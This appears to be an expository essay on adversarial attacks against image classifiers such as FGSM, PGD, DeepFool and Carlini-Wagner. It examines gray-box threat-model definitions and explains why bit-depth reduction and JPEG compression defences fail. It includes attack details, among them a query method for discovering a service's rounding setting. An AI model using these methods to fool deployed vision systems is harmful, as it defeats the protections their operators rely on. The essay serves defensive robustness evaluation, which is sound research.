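# Gray-box attacks on image classifiers, and why bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression fail against them

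## Adversarial images and pre-processing defences

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has changed slightly to make an image classifier get it wrong. A person usually can't see the change. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) first reported the effect for deep neural networks, and researchers have been proposing defences ever since. One family of defences transforms every image before the classifier processes it, to try to remove the attacker's change. Bit-depth reduction (rounding each pixel value to one of a few levels) and JPEG compression are among the transformations that need the least computation.

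Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression are weak defences against adversarial images. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested both against a "gray-box" attacker, who has the network's weights but doesn't know about the transformation. Both did badly, even though the network had been trained on transformed images. Cropping and two more elaborate transformations held up better.

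### Images, classifiers and two gradients

A colour image is an array of numbers, one for each of three colour channels at each pixel. We scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1 and call the array x. At 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of many standard networks, x holds 150,528 numbers.

A classifier h assigns a label h(x) to an image x. A neural network computes one score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The label h(x) is the class with the highest probability. Every step before that final choice is differentiable at nearly every point, so calculus gives the rate at which any output changes with any number used to compute it.

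A classifier's output depends on the network's weights and the image's pixel values. Let the loss ℓ(x, y) be large when the network gives the true label y of image x a low probability. Engineers train a network by holding the images fixed, taking the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson, 2018) sets out the two problems side by side. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so anyone who has the weights can attack the network with ordinary training software.

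### Measuring the change

The attacker has to keep the change small, or the exercise is pointless (one can always swap the photograph of a cat for a photograph of a dog). Call the altered image x′ and the perturbation δ = x′ − x. Two measures of its size recur throughout the literature:

- The maximum-change norm, written L∞ and also called the Chebyshev distance, is the largest change to any single pixel value. A limit of ε on it lets every pixel value move by up to ε.
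- The Euclidean norm, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker can spend an L2 allowance on a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.

Neither norm matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They use these norms largely because earlier work did.

An L2 length means little until one knows how long the image itself is. Guo and colleagues therefore report the normalised L2 dissimilarity, which averages the ratio of the two lengths over N images:

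(1/N) · Σ ‖xₙ − xₙ′‖₂ / ‖xₙ‖₂

A value of 0.06 means that the perturbation's L2 norm is 6% of the image's. When an attack changes every pixel value by exactly ε, the ratio is ε divided by the image's root-mean-square pixel value. For example, ε = 0.03 on an image with a root-mean-square of 0.5 gives 0.06.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack needs only h(x′) ≠ h(x), whereas a targeted attack needs h(x′) to be a specific wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. The untargeted standard is rather lenient on a dataset with many similar classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that an attack can meet it by making the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Guo and colleagues study only untargeted attacks.

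### The fast gradient sign method, by hand

The simplest attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y))

Suppose a linear classifier gives a three-pixel image the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and answers "cat" when s is positive and "dog" otherwise. The image x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) has the score 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, so the classifier correctly answers "cat". The loss rises as s falls, so the signs of its gradient are (−, +, −). Changing each pixel by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its sign gives the attacker x′ = (0.4, 0.5, 0.5), which has the score 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.2, so the classifier now answers "dog".

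Changing each pixel by at most 0.1 moved the score by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (2 + 3 + 1). Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial images by the fact that this sum grows with the number of pixels. If the weights have average magnitude m, then n pixels shift the score by εmn, so with 150,528 inputs a very small ε is enough. In their best-known example, ε = 0.007 changes the label given by GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still reproduces the figure showing this example.

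For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation that the L∞ limit allows. A deep network is only roughly linear, so the gradient at the starting image becomes a less reliable guide the further the attacker moves from that image. Carlini and Wagner describe FGSM as designed to be "fast, rather than optimal".

### Attacks that take more than one step

The obvious way to improve FGSM is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues did this with a method that most later papers call iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM. At each step, they changed each pixel value by 1 (on the scale of 0 to 255), then clipped the result so that no value differed from the original by more than ε. They compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 network even at ε = 2, but increasing ε barely improved the attack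 until ε passed 32, when noise mostly obscured the image. The iterative versions fooled the network more often, with finer perturbations.

The meaning of ε varies between papers. In Guo and colleagues' formula for I-FGSM, ε is the size of each step, and pixel values are clipped only to the valid range from 0 to 1, not to an ε-neighbourhood. They take ten steps and increase ε to strengthen the attack.

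Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is a close relative. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of size α as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(xᵗ, y)) )

where Π moves the result back to the nearest point in the set of allowed images. For an L∞ limit Π is just clipping, so PGD amounts to Kurakin's method with a random starting point inside the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of five images and found the final losses tightly bunched. They conjecture from this that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better within the same limit.

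DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, works differently. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, jumps straight to the decision boundary (the surface where the label changes), and repeats until the label really does change. For a two-class score f the jump is

r = − f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

For the three-pixel image, this gives r = −(0.4/14) · (2, −3, 1), or about (−0.057, 0.086, −0.029). Its Euclidean length is 0.107, compared with 0.173 for the FGSM perturbation above. Multiplying r by 1.02 moves the image just over the boundary.

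The gap is far wider on real images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average ratio of perturbation length to image length, which is the same quantity as the normalised L2 dissimilarity. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, this ratio was 0.0019 with DeepFool and 0.047 with FGSM. For CaffeNet, an older network, it was 0.0027 with DeepFool and 0.035 with FGSM. Part of the gap arises because they used a single ε for FGSM on all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and most images would have needed a smaller one.

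The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, CW-L2, hands the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Let a(x′) be the logit of the original label minus the highest logit among all other labels, so that a(x′) is negative once the label has changed. The untargeted version minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( a(x′), −κ )

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second rewards a change of label. The constant c balances the two terms, and κ sets how far the new label's score must exceed the others before the reward stops growing. Carlini and Wagner search for the best c with 20 rounds of binary search, each running up to 10,000 optimisation steps. Guo and colleagues use the same name for an attack that fixes c at 10 and runs 100 steps, which takes far less computation.

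### Smallest perturbation or fixed budget

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts gradient-based attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks, such as FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD, maximise the classifier's error within a set limit on the size of the perturbation. Minimum-norm attacks, such as DeepFool and CW-L2, look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) makes the same distinction but calls the fixed-budget family "maximum-confidence" attacks.

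Researchers score fixed-budget attacks by the share of images they fool at a given ε, and minimum-norm attacks by the mean or median size of their perturbations. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, favour minimum-norm attacks for evaluation because the results show robustness at every budget instead of at one.

When the defence is a transformation of the image, though, the choice of attack family can decide the result. A minimum-norm attack stops as soon as the label flips, which leaves its image only just on the wrong side of the boundary. After the 1.02 multiplication, DeepFool's three-pixel image has a score of −0.008, and brightening the first pixel by 0.005 restores the label "cat". The FGSM image has a score of −0.2, and the same repair would take a change of more than 0.1. A transformation can therefore do very well against DeepFool or CW-L2 while barely changing the image,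 and that success is little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who pushed the image slightly further past the boundary.

Researchers disagree about whether to enlarge the perturbations these attacks produce. Guo and colleagues do so, multiplying the finished CW-L2 perturbation by a factor of at least 1 and increasing DeepFool's step size, to compare all four of their attacks at equal normalised L2 dissimilarity. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), who propose a defence based on JPEG compression in *SHIELD*, do not, because it "would violate the attacks' optimization criteria". It would, but a real attacker has no reason to respect those criteria and would accept a slightly larger perturbation if the minimal one kept failing, so the enlarged attacks are the more informative test. CW-L2 has a built-in parameter for this purpose, κ, but both groups leave it at 0, Das and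 colleagues because higher values take too much computation.

### Transfer between networks

An adversarial image made with one network's gradients often fools another network too. Researchers call this transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. An attacker who lacks the target's weights can therefore sometimes train a substitute network, make an adversarial image against it, and send that image to the target.

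Adversarial images tend to transfer between networks, but often only partly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on handwritten digits, one normally and the other partly on adversarial images. FGSM images made on the normal network fooled that network 89.4% of the time, while images made on the adversarially trained network fooled the normal one only 40.9% of the time. In *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018), a targeted image fooled ResNet-50 with high confidence, but VGG-16, a different architecture, labelled it correctly, so the attack failed even by the untargeted standard. Transfer also seems to depend on how far past the decision boundary an image lies, since Carlini and Wagner recommend high-confidence adversarial images for testing whether a defence blocks transfer.

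### Putting a transformation in front of the network

A pre-processing defence is a function g applied to every image before classification, so the system computes h(g(x)) instead of h(x). The defender wants the transformed adversarial image g(x′) to get the same label that h gives the clean original x, i.e. h(g(x′)) = h(x).

The transformation g must remove enough of the perturbation to undo the attack while leaving the picture recognisable to the network. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since painting every image uniformly grey removes all perturbations and doing nothing preserves all pictures. Every useful transformation lies between these extremes, and a harsher setting generally removes more of the perturbation but causes more mistakes on clean images. Retraining the network on transformed images is an attempt to reduce those mistakes.

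An attacker who knows the classifier h but not the pre-processing step g computes gradients for h alone, so the attack succeeds only if the adversarial image transfers from h to the combined system of g and h. Kurakin and colleagues in effect tested this kind of transfer when they made adversarial images for an Inception network, printed them, photographed the prints with a phone, and gave the photographs to the same network. The network still misclassified a large fraction of them, although printing and rephotographing changes an image in many ways and the attack did not account for the camera. Altering the pixels, even substantially, is therefore not enough by itself to stop an attack.

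Researchers usually test these defences with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1.2 million images for training and 50,000 for testing. Guo and colleagues use this network and dataset, and Das and colleagues use a variant of ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 of Guo and colleagues ranks the correct label first for about 76% of clean images, which they treat as the upper limit for any defence. An accuracy of 50% under attack is about two thirds of that limit.

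## Stating what a gray-box attacker knows

An accuracy of 50% under attack may be good or bad, depending on what the attacker wants, can change and knows. Security researchers specify these in a threat model. In tests of pre-processing defences, the attacker usually wants any wrong label and can change the image only up to some limit. The attacker's knowledge takes longer to specify because it may cover the network, the transformation in front of it, both or neither.

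### Eight things to settle

A threat model for a pre-processing defence should specify the eight items below. The gray-box column uses Guo and colleagues' definition, and "not stated" marks the items it leaves out.

| | White-box attacker | Gray-box attacker | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network architecture | Knows | Knows | Varies |
| Weights of the network that classifies | Has | Has | Lacks |
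| Training data | Knows | Not stated | Varies |
| Training method | Knows | Not stated | Varies |
| Transformation | Knows | Doesn't know | Usually doesn't know |
| Its parameters | Knows | Doesn't know | Usually doesn't know |
| Its random draws | Knows only the distribution | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| Query access | Has | Not stated | Varies |

The row for weights has to specify which network's weights the attacker has, because retraining creates a second network. Suppose an attacker has the original network's weights but the system runs the retrained network. This is a black-box attacker according to the table, even though both networks have the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs.

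The transformation and its parameters have separate rows because an attacker can learn one without the other. An attacker can easily guess that a website compresses uploads as JPEGs, but would find it harder to guess that the quality setting is 75 out of 100, the value Guo and colleagues chose.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that a white-box attacker knows the network, the defence and the distribution of any randomness used at test time, but not the random values drawn. Total variation minimisation, for example, rebuilds an image from a random subset of its pixels. The attacker may know that the defence keeps each pixel with probability one half, but not which pixels it will keep. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression involve no randomness, so an attacker who knows the transformation and its parameters can compute exactly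 the image that the network will receive.

Query access means that the attacker can submit images to the running system and see its output. In its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the classifier's confidence scores or logits, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label.

Even a black-box attacker starts with some knowledge. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in their survey *Wild Patterns* that anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels. The attacker also knows roughly what kind of pictures the classifier was trained on, since a network that tells animals apart must have been trained on pictures of animals.

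### The definition, and an experiment that strains it

Guo and colleagues define their gray-box attacker as one who knows the network's architecture and weights but is "unaware of the defense strategy". They contrast this with a black-box attacker, who must rely on transfer.

The definition fits their first experiment well. They used the weights of an ordinary ResNet-50 to make adversarial images, then transformed those images before giving them to the same network.

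They then retrained the network on transformed images and tested it on the same adversarial images. They call this a black-box setting because the attacker has only the original network's weights, not the retrained network's.

In the final gray-box experiment by Guo and colleagues, the attacker also gets the retrained network's weights and uses them to make new adversarial images. This makes the definition of gray-box ambiguous, because retraining is part of the defence strategy and the attacker has the result. The attacker lacks only "access to the input transformations applied at test time". The transformation helped to shape the weights, but the attacker hasn't been told what it was. Guo and colleagues come close to acknowledging this ambiguity when they compare their defences with adversarial training (training on adversarial images). They write that "part of the defense strategy" is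 unknown to the attacker, and that this favours their side of the comparison.

An attacker who has the weights of a network trained on transformed images may be able to work out which transformation was used. Das and colleagues retrained eight networks, each on images compressed at a different JPEG quality, and found that each performed best on images compressed at the quality it was trained on. An attacker could therefore apply a list of candidate transformations to a few thousand ordinary photographs and see which gave the highest accuracy. This would work less well for mild settings, which barely affect accuracy. The attacker in Guo and colleagues' experiment does not try this and attacks the network as if its inputs were not transformed.

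In reporting this experiment's results, the paper describes cropping, total variation minimisation and image quilting as fairly robust "in the white-box setting". This is presumably a slip, since the experiment is headed "Gray Box" and the attacker never uses the transformation. A reader who saw only that sentence would mistake an accuracy of up to 50% for a result against a fully informed attacker.

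### Other meanings of "gray-box"

Das and colleagues also use the term "gray-box" inconsistently in their work on SHIELD, a defence based on JPEG compression. SHIELD compresses each 8-by-8 block of the image at a randomly chosen quality and has several retrained networks vote on the label. Das and colleagues define a gray-box attacker much as Guo and colleagues do, as someone who has all the weights of a network trained on clean images but no knowledge of the defence. When they retrain the network and leave the attacker with the original weights, they call the set-up black-box in the main text but gray-box in a figure caption for the same experiment.

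A later paper, *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019), gives another description of SHIELD's original test, in which the gray-box attacker knew the architecture but had no weights. Both descriptions have some basis, because the attacker had all the weights of the original network but none from the retrained networks that cast the votes.

Meng and Chen (2017) define the terms differently in *MagNet*. Their defence uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, to make an adversarial image more like a normal one before classification. They assume throughout that the attacker has the classifier's weights, so the labels describe only what the attacker knows about the defence. A "blackbox" attacker lacks the defence's parameters, while a "graybox" attacker also lacks them but knows everything else about the defence, including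 its structure and training set. The attacker Guo and colleagues call gray-box is therefore close to the one Meng and Chen call blackbox.

MagNet's accuracy depends heavily on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knew the autoencoder's parameters and used Carlini and Wagner's method reduced accuracy on adversarial images to 0. Meng and Chen then trained several different autoencoders and had the system pick one at random for each use, a choice they compare to a cryptographic key. Accuracy was 80% against an attacker who could not predict which autoencoder the system would pick.

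Guo and colleagues' gray-box attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know the transformation. Biggio and Roli use "gray-box" for nearly the opposite. They describe an attacker's knowledge by four components: the training data, the feature representation (the form in which inputs reach the learner), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Their typical gray-box attacker knows the representation and the kind of algorithm but has neither the training data nor the weights, and so has to rely on transfer from a surrogate trained on similar data. If the transformation counts as part of the feature representation, which seems reasonable, then this attacker knows the transformation.

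NIST uses "gray-box" for everything between black-box and white-box. Its examples include an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters, and one who has the model and its parameters but not the training data. None of its examples is an attacker who has the weights but doesn't know about a defence. NIST addresses knowledge of defences in its entry on white-box attacks. It says these cover adaptive attacks, in which the researcher explicitly tracks what the attacker knows about the defences.

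Surveys also define the term inconsistently. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same definition as Guo and colleagues, in which the attacker knows the classifier but not the defence on top of it. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on models that handle several kinds of input, lists "widely used defenses" among the things a grey-box attacker may know. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) uses "grey-box" as another name for a transfer attack.

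Athalye and colleagues noticed the problem early and declined to redefine the terms "yet again". They advise researchers to list what the attacker may see and what the defender keeps secret. Their list covers the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the test-time randomness (the values or only their distribution) and, if the weights are secret, query access and the type of output. The table above adds separate rows for the transformation and its parameters because a gray-box test of a pre-processing defence withholds them from the attacker. A 2021 survey, *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, similarly advises that anyone reporting a gray-box attack needs to show how much the attacker knows and doesn't know.

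### The case for gray-box testing

An attacker can often get a network's weights, the numbers that define it, without the pipeline that prepares its images. Biggio and Roli observe that people commonly reuse large networks trained on ImageNet in their own systems. Anyone can download such a network, while the code that resizes and compresses incoming images stays on a company's server. A stolen weights file need not contain that code either.

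Attackers may also rarely have full knowledge of a defence in practice. Cornelius and colleagues say that they typically do not, and that an attacker who did might already control the defender's system and not need adversarial images. That seems too strong for a pre-processing defence, because an attacker can learn from a published paper or an employee that a service compresses images to quality 75, without controlling the service's system.

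*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a deployed classifier as a sensor, a pre-processing module and a network in sequence, and treats it as more realistic that the attacker can alter only what enters the pre-processing module. This limit on access justifies including the transformation in the test, but it doesn't justify assuming that the attacker is unaware of the transformation. The same paper recommends that attackers take pre-processing into account.

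*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) grants that secrecy may also make a well-built system's weaknesses harder to find, because attackers first have to figure out how the system works. A defender who has done everything else properly loses little by keeping the compression settings secret, but secrecy becomes a problem when the defense relies mostly on it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and small secrets

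The main objection to gray-box testing comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. In the modern version of this principle, the algorithm may be public and only a key has to stay secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, applies the principle by telling researchers to assume that the attacker knows everything about how a defence works. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box testing has since become the most common choice in robustness research because it allows the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately.

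Guo and colleagues themselves invoke Kerckhoffs's principle. They criticise defences that assume a particular kind of attack, because an attacker can change methods to get around them. They also say they want transformations that still work when the attacker has information about the defence. Their gray-box experiments don't test this, and they leave attacks designed to circumvent their transformations to future work.

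The guidelines allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The choice of transformation meets neither condition well.

A secret transformation is easy to replace only if the network has not been retrained for it. A defender who has trained a network on 3-bit images and then learns that attackers know this must choose another transformation and train again. Das and colleagues used a cluster of 12 graphics processors for their retraining. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) proposes a transformation with a secret key and still counts the key as replaceable, although replacing it means retraining the model.

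The secret looks easy to find because there are so few candidates. Reducing an image from the usual 8 bits per value leaves seven possible settings, from 1 bit to 7, and JPEG software typically offers about a hundred quality levels. An attacker who suspects one of these two transformations has about 107 possibilities to try. That is fewer than the 128 values of a seven-bit key, whereas modern ciphers use keys of 128 bits or more. Neighbouring JPEG qualities differ so little that a dozen well-spaced guesses would probably be enough.

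An attacker with query access may hardly need to guess the bit depth. Suppose a service reduces images to 3 bits and returns confidence scores. The attacker uploads a plain gray image with every pixel value at 115 out of 255, then another at 122. Rounding to eight levels turns both into the same image, so their scores match exactly. Without rounding, the scores would almost certainly differ slightly. A third image at 130 rounds to the next level and gets different scores. A few dozen more uploads would locate every threshold.

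The attacker could also search for one perturbation that fools the network under every likely transformation, without first identifying which one is in use. Meng and Chen rely on this being hard when the system picks from a large and varied collection of defences, but a few standard compression settings don't make up such a collection.

Athalye and colleagues believe that any compelling threat model should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. When a network is retrained on transformed images, the transformation is part of the training algorithm. A gray-box test of such a network therefore cannot meet this minimum, because it withholds the transformation from the attacker.

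Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defence to use randomness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts a defence that makes fresh random choices for each image, provided the attacker knows their distribution. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, build a defence around a secret key and publish everything else. They also call their attacker gray-box, although this attacker knows the system's architecture and training data and can observe its outputs. In Guo and colleagues' gray-box test, the attacker knows neither the method nor the random draws, so hiding each may contribute to a good score for total variation minimisation or image quilting. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression make no random draws, so an attacker who learns the method and its setting knows the whole defence.

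These objections weaken favourable gray-box results much more than unfavourable ones. An attacker who knows the transformation can ignore it and run the gray-box attack anyway, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong. A defence that fails the gray-box test must therefore also fail the white-box test. Passing is weaker evidence, because the defence may still fail once the attacker learns about the transformation. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression did badly in the gray-box test, and an attacker who knew more would do at least as well against them. Their defenders would have to argue that the attacker knew too much, because real attackers seldom have the classifier's weights.

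### Two deployments to classify

Two invented cases show how the list applies. In the first, a photo-sharing site screens uploads with an open-weight classifier that it downloaded and left unchanged. The site recompresses every upload as a JPEG before classification and has never published the quality setting. In the second, an insurer retrains its own network on 3-bit images to sort photographs of damaged cars. The insurer describes the rounding in a public technical report, keeps the weights on its own servers, and returns only a label to anyone who submits a photograph.

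An attacker on the photo-sharing site has the classifier's architecture and weights. If the attacker doesn't know that the site recompresses photographs, this is the gray-box setting of Guo and colleagues' first experiment, before any retraining. But if the site shows users the recompressed photographs, anyone can upload a picture, download it and read the compression setting from the file, because a JPEG file contains the table of numbers that determined how coarsely the software rounded the image. JPEG compression isn't random, so an attacker who knows the setting can reproduce it exactly, which makes the attack white-box.

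The insurer's attacker knows the transformation and its parameters and can submit queries, but doesn't have the weights. By the table's definitions, this attacker is black-box, though unusually well informed. Biggio and Roli would probably say gray-box if the attacker also knows what kind of network the insurer uses. Guo and colleagues' gray-box results don't apply directly, because their attacker had the weights but didn't know the transformation. If a former employee leaks the weights, the insurer's attacker becomes white-box, because the insurer has already published the rest.

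## What bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression do to a perturbation

Both transformations lose information by rounding. Bit-depth reduction rounds the pixel values. JPEG compression first represents each small block of the image as a sum of wave patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern. In both cases, the effect on a perturbation depends on its size relative to the rounding step and on where the unperturbed values lie between rounding levels.

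### Rounding the pixels

To reduce a pixel value x between 0 and 1 to k evenly spaced levels, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, use the formula

g(x) = ⌊(k − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1)

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. Guo and colleagues reduce images to 3 bits, which gives k = 8 levels: 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. Neighbouring levels are 1/7 (about 0.143) apart, and the thresholds lie halfway between them, at 1/14, 3/14 and so on up to 13/14.

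Suppose an attack raises a pixel value by 8/255, or 0.031. A pixel at 0.40 rises to 0.431. Both values round to 3/7, so the change disappears. A pixel at 0.48 rises to 0.511, crossing the rounding threshold at 0.5. Its rounded value therefore goes from 3/7 to 4/7, which changes the network's input by 0.143.

If pixel values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, then 7 × 8/255 of them, or about 22%, lie close enough below one of the seven thresholds for the perturbation to make them round up to the next level. The average change after rounding is 0.22 × 0.143 = 0.031, the same as before rounding. Rounding erases the perturbation in 78% of the pixels and makes it 4.6 times larger in the rest. The perturbation's L2 norm more than doubles, because squaring gives the larger changes more weight.

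This calculation is only an illustration, and it assumes rounding to the nearest level. Some software instead drops the lowest five bits of each 8-bit value, which moves the thresholds to 32, 64 and so on up to 224. A rise of 8 still carries 56 of the 256 possible values over a threshold, the same number as with rounding.

The average matters because FGSM's effect on a linear classifier, a score shift of εmn for n weights of magnitude m, is a sum over all the pixels. After rounding, each pixel changes by either 0 or 0.143, but the expected change is still ε. With 150,528 inputs, the expected score shift is about 4,720m. If the pixels changed independently, the standard deviation would be about 23m, or half a percent of the shift. Real pixels don't change independently (a patch of clear sky may change all together or not at all), so the true standard deviation is larger. A deep network isn't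 linear, but this calculation gives no reason to expect rounding to cancel the attack.

The same thing happens with the three-pixel classifier from the FGSM example, whose score is s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃. Rounded to 3 bits, the original image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) becomes (4/7, 3/7, 4/7) and scores 3/7, so it is still classified as "cat". The FGSM image (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) becomes (3/7, 4/7, 4/7) and scores −2/7, so it is still classified as "dog", and the gap between the two scores widens from 0.6 to 0.71. The DeepFool image, which was just past the decision boundary, becomes (3/7, 3/7, 4/7) and scores 1/7, so rounding restores the "cat" label.

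### Images that rounding does protect

The average change survives only if enough pixel values lie near thresholds. A black pixel is at 0, and the first threshold is at 0.071, so raising the pixel by 0.031 has no effect after rounding. The same is true of lowering a white pixel by 0.031. A scanned page of text consists almost entirely of black and white pixels, so 3-bit rounding would remove nearly the whole perturbation. But in a patch of plain grey at 0.49, an attack that raises every pixel by 0.031 pushes them all past the threshold at 0.5, and they all round to the next level up.

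Chen and colleagues investigated why rounding seemed to protect handwritten digits but not photographs. They used several datasets, including MNIST (28-by-28 grey images of digits) and CIFAR-10 (32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes), and their attacker knew about the rounding. On MNIST, rounding to two levels raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75%, even though the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3. Accuracy on clean digits fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%. On CIFAR-10, where the attacker could change each value by only 2/255, rounding to two levels raised accuracy under attack from 4% to 18% but cut accuracy on clean photographs from 95% to 38%.

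The attacker has far fewer possible images to choose from on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Chen and colleagues found that in the median digit, the attacker could push only about 47 of the 784 pixels to the other level, which leaves 2⁴⁷ possible rounded images. For CIFAR-10, they used 300 representative colours instead of evenly spaced levels, and the corresponding number was 300²⁷⁶.

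Their toy example shows why no choice of levels avoids this problem. Each image is a single pixel, and the range from 0 to 1 is divided into many narrow bands that alternate between two classes. With only a few levels, images from both classes are rounded to the same level, so the classifier can't tell them apart. If there are as many levels as bands, the levels are so close together that a small perturbation moves an image from one to the next. Well-separated data avoid the problem because no images fall in the gaps between clusters, so the thresholds can go there.

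Chen and colleagues support this with a proof for an idealised case in which every pixel is a slightly noisy copy of one of a few well-separated values. If the defender locates those values to within ν, and they are more than 16ν apart, then an attack that changes each pixel by up to 5ν does no more harm than an error of ν in the values themselves. The network still has to tolerate errors of that size. For MNIST, they could also check every rounded image the attacker could produce. When the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1, 96.4% of 10,000 test digits provably keep their correct label.

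Photographs have no such gaps, and choosing the levels to fit the data didn't help much. With 300 colours chosen from the most common in CIFAR-10, and no retraining, accuracy under attack was 7.6%. Even on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows clothes, bit-depth reduction worked much less well than on the digits. With two levels and a perturbation limit of 0.1, accuracy under attack was 38%, and clean accuracy fell by 14 points. A good result on digits is therefore little evidence that bit-depth reduction will work on photographs.

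### JPEG, step by step

The JPEG standard, published by the ITU (the International Telecommunication Union), defines the cosine transform and the rounding. With the usual settings, a colour image goes through these steps:

1. The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel, called luminance, and two colour channels, called chrominance. Each new value is a weighted sum of the three old ones.
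2. It replaces each 2-by-2 square of chrominance values with their average. This is chroma subsampling, and it exploits the eye's poor resolution for colour.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values, subtracts 128 from each value (on the scale of 0 to 255), and computes the discrete cosine transform of each block.
4. It divides each of the 64 resulting coefficients by a step size from a quantisation table and rounds to the nearest whole number.
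5. It packs those whole numbers into a file without further loss.
6. The decoder multiplies each number by its step size, inverts the cosine transform, adds 128, enlarges the chrominance channels and converts back to red, green and blue.

The cosine transform expresses a block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns. For pixel values s(x, y), with x and y running from 0 to 7, the strength of the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

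S(u, v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ s(x, y) · cos((2x+1)uπ/16) · cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

where C(0) = 1/√2 and C is 1 otherwise. The pattern with u = v = 0 is constant across the block. The one with u = v = 7 alternates in sign from each pixel to its neighbours, like a checkerboard, and is strongest in the middle. With this scaling the transform preserves Euclidean length, so a perturbation has the same L2 norm whether one measures it in pixels or in coefficients.

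The step sizes determine what JPEG discards. In the widely used libjpeg library, the standard luminance table has entries from 10 to 121, as listed in Debian's copy of *jcparam.c*. For a quality setting Q of 50 or more, the library multiplies the table by 200 − 2Q percent. Quality 75, the library's default and the setting Guo and colleagues used, therefore halves every entry. After rounding, the luminance steps range from 5 to 61, with 8 for the constant term and 50 for the highest frequency.

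The table was designed for human viewers, not neural networks. According to the annex that contains it, ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993), its entries come from experiments on human vision, and halving them usually gives a picture "nearly indistinguishable" from the source.

### Which perturbations survive JPEG

Random colour noise survives JPEG compression poorly. Suppose an attack changes the red, green and blue values of every pixel by 8 grey levels (8/255), each up or down at random. After the colour conversion, each of the three new channels typically changes by about 5. Averaging 2-by-2 squares then halves the change in the two chrominance channels, to about 2.5. At quality 75 the chrominance quantisation steps range from 9 to 50, so in a flat block the encoder rounds almost all of the chrominance change to zero.

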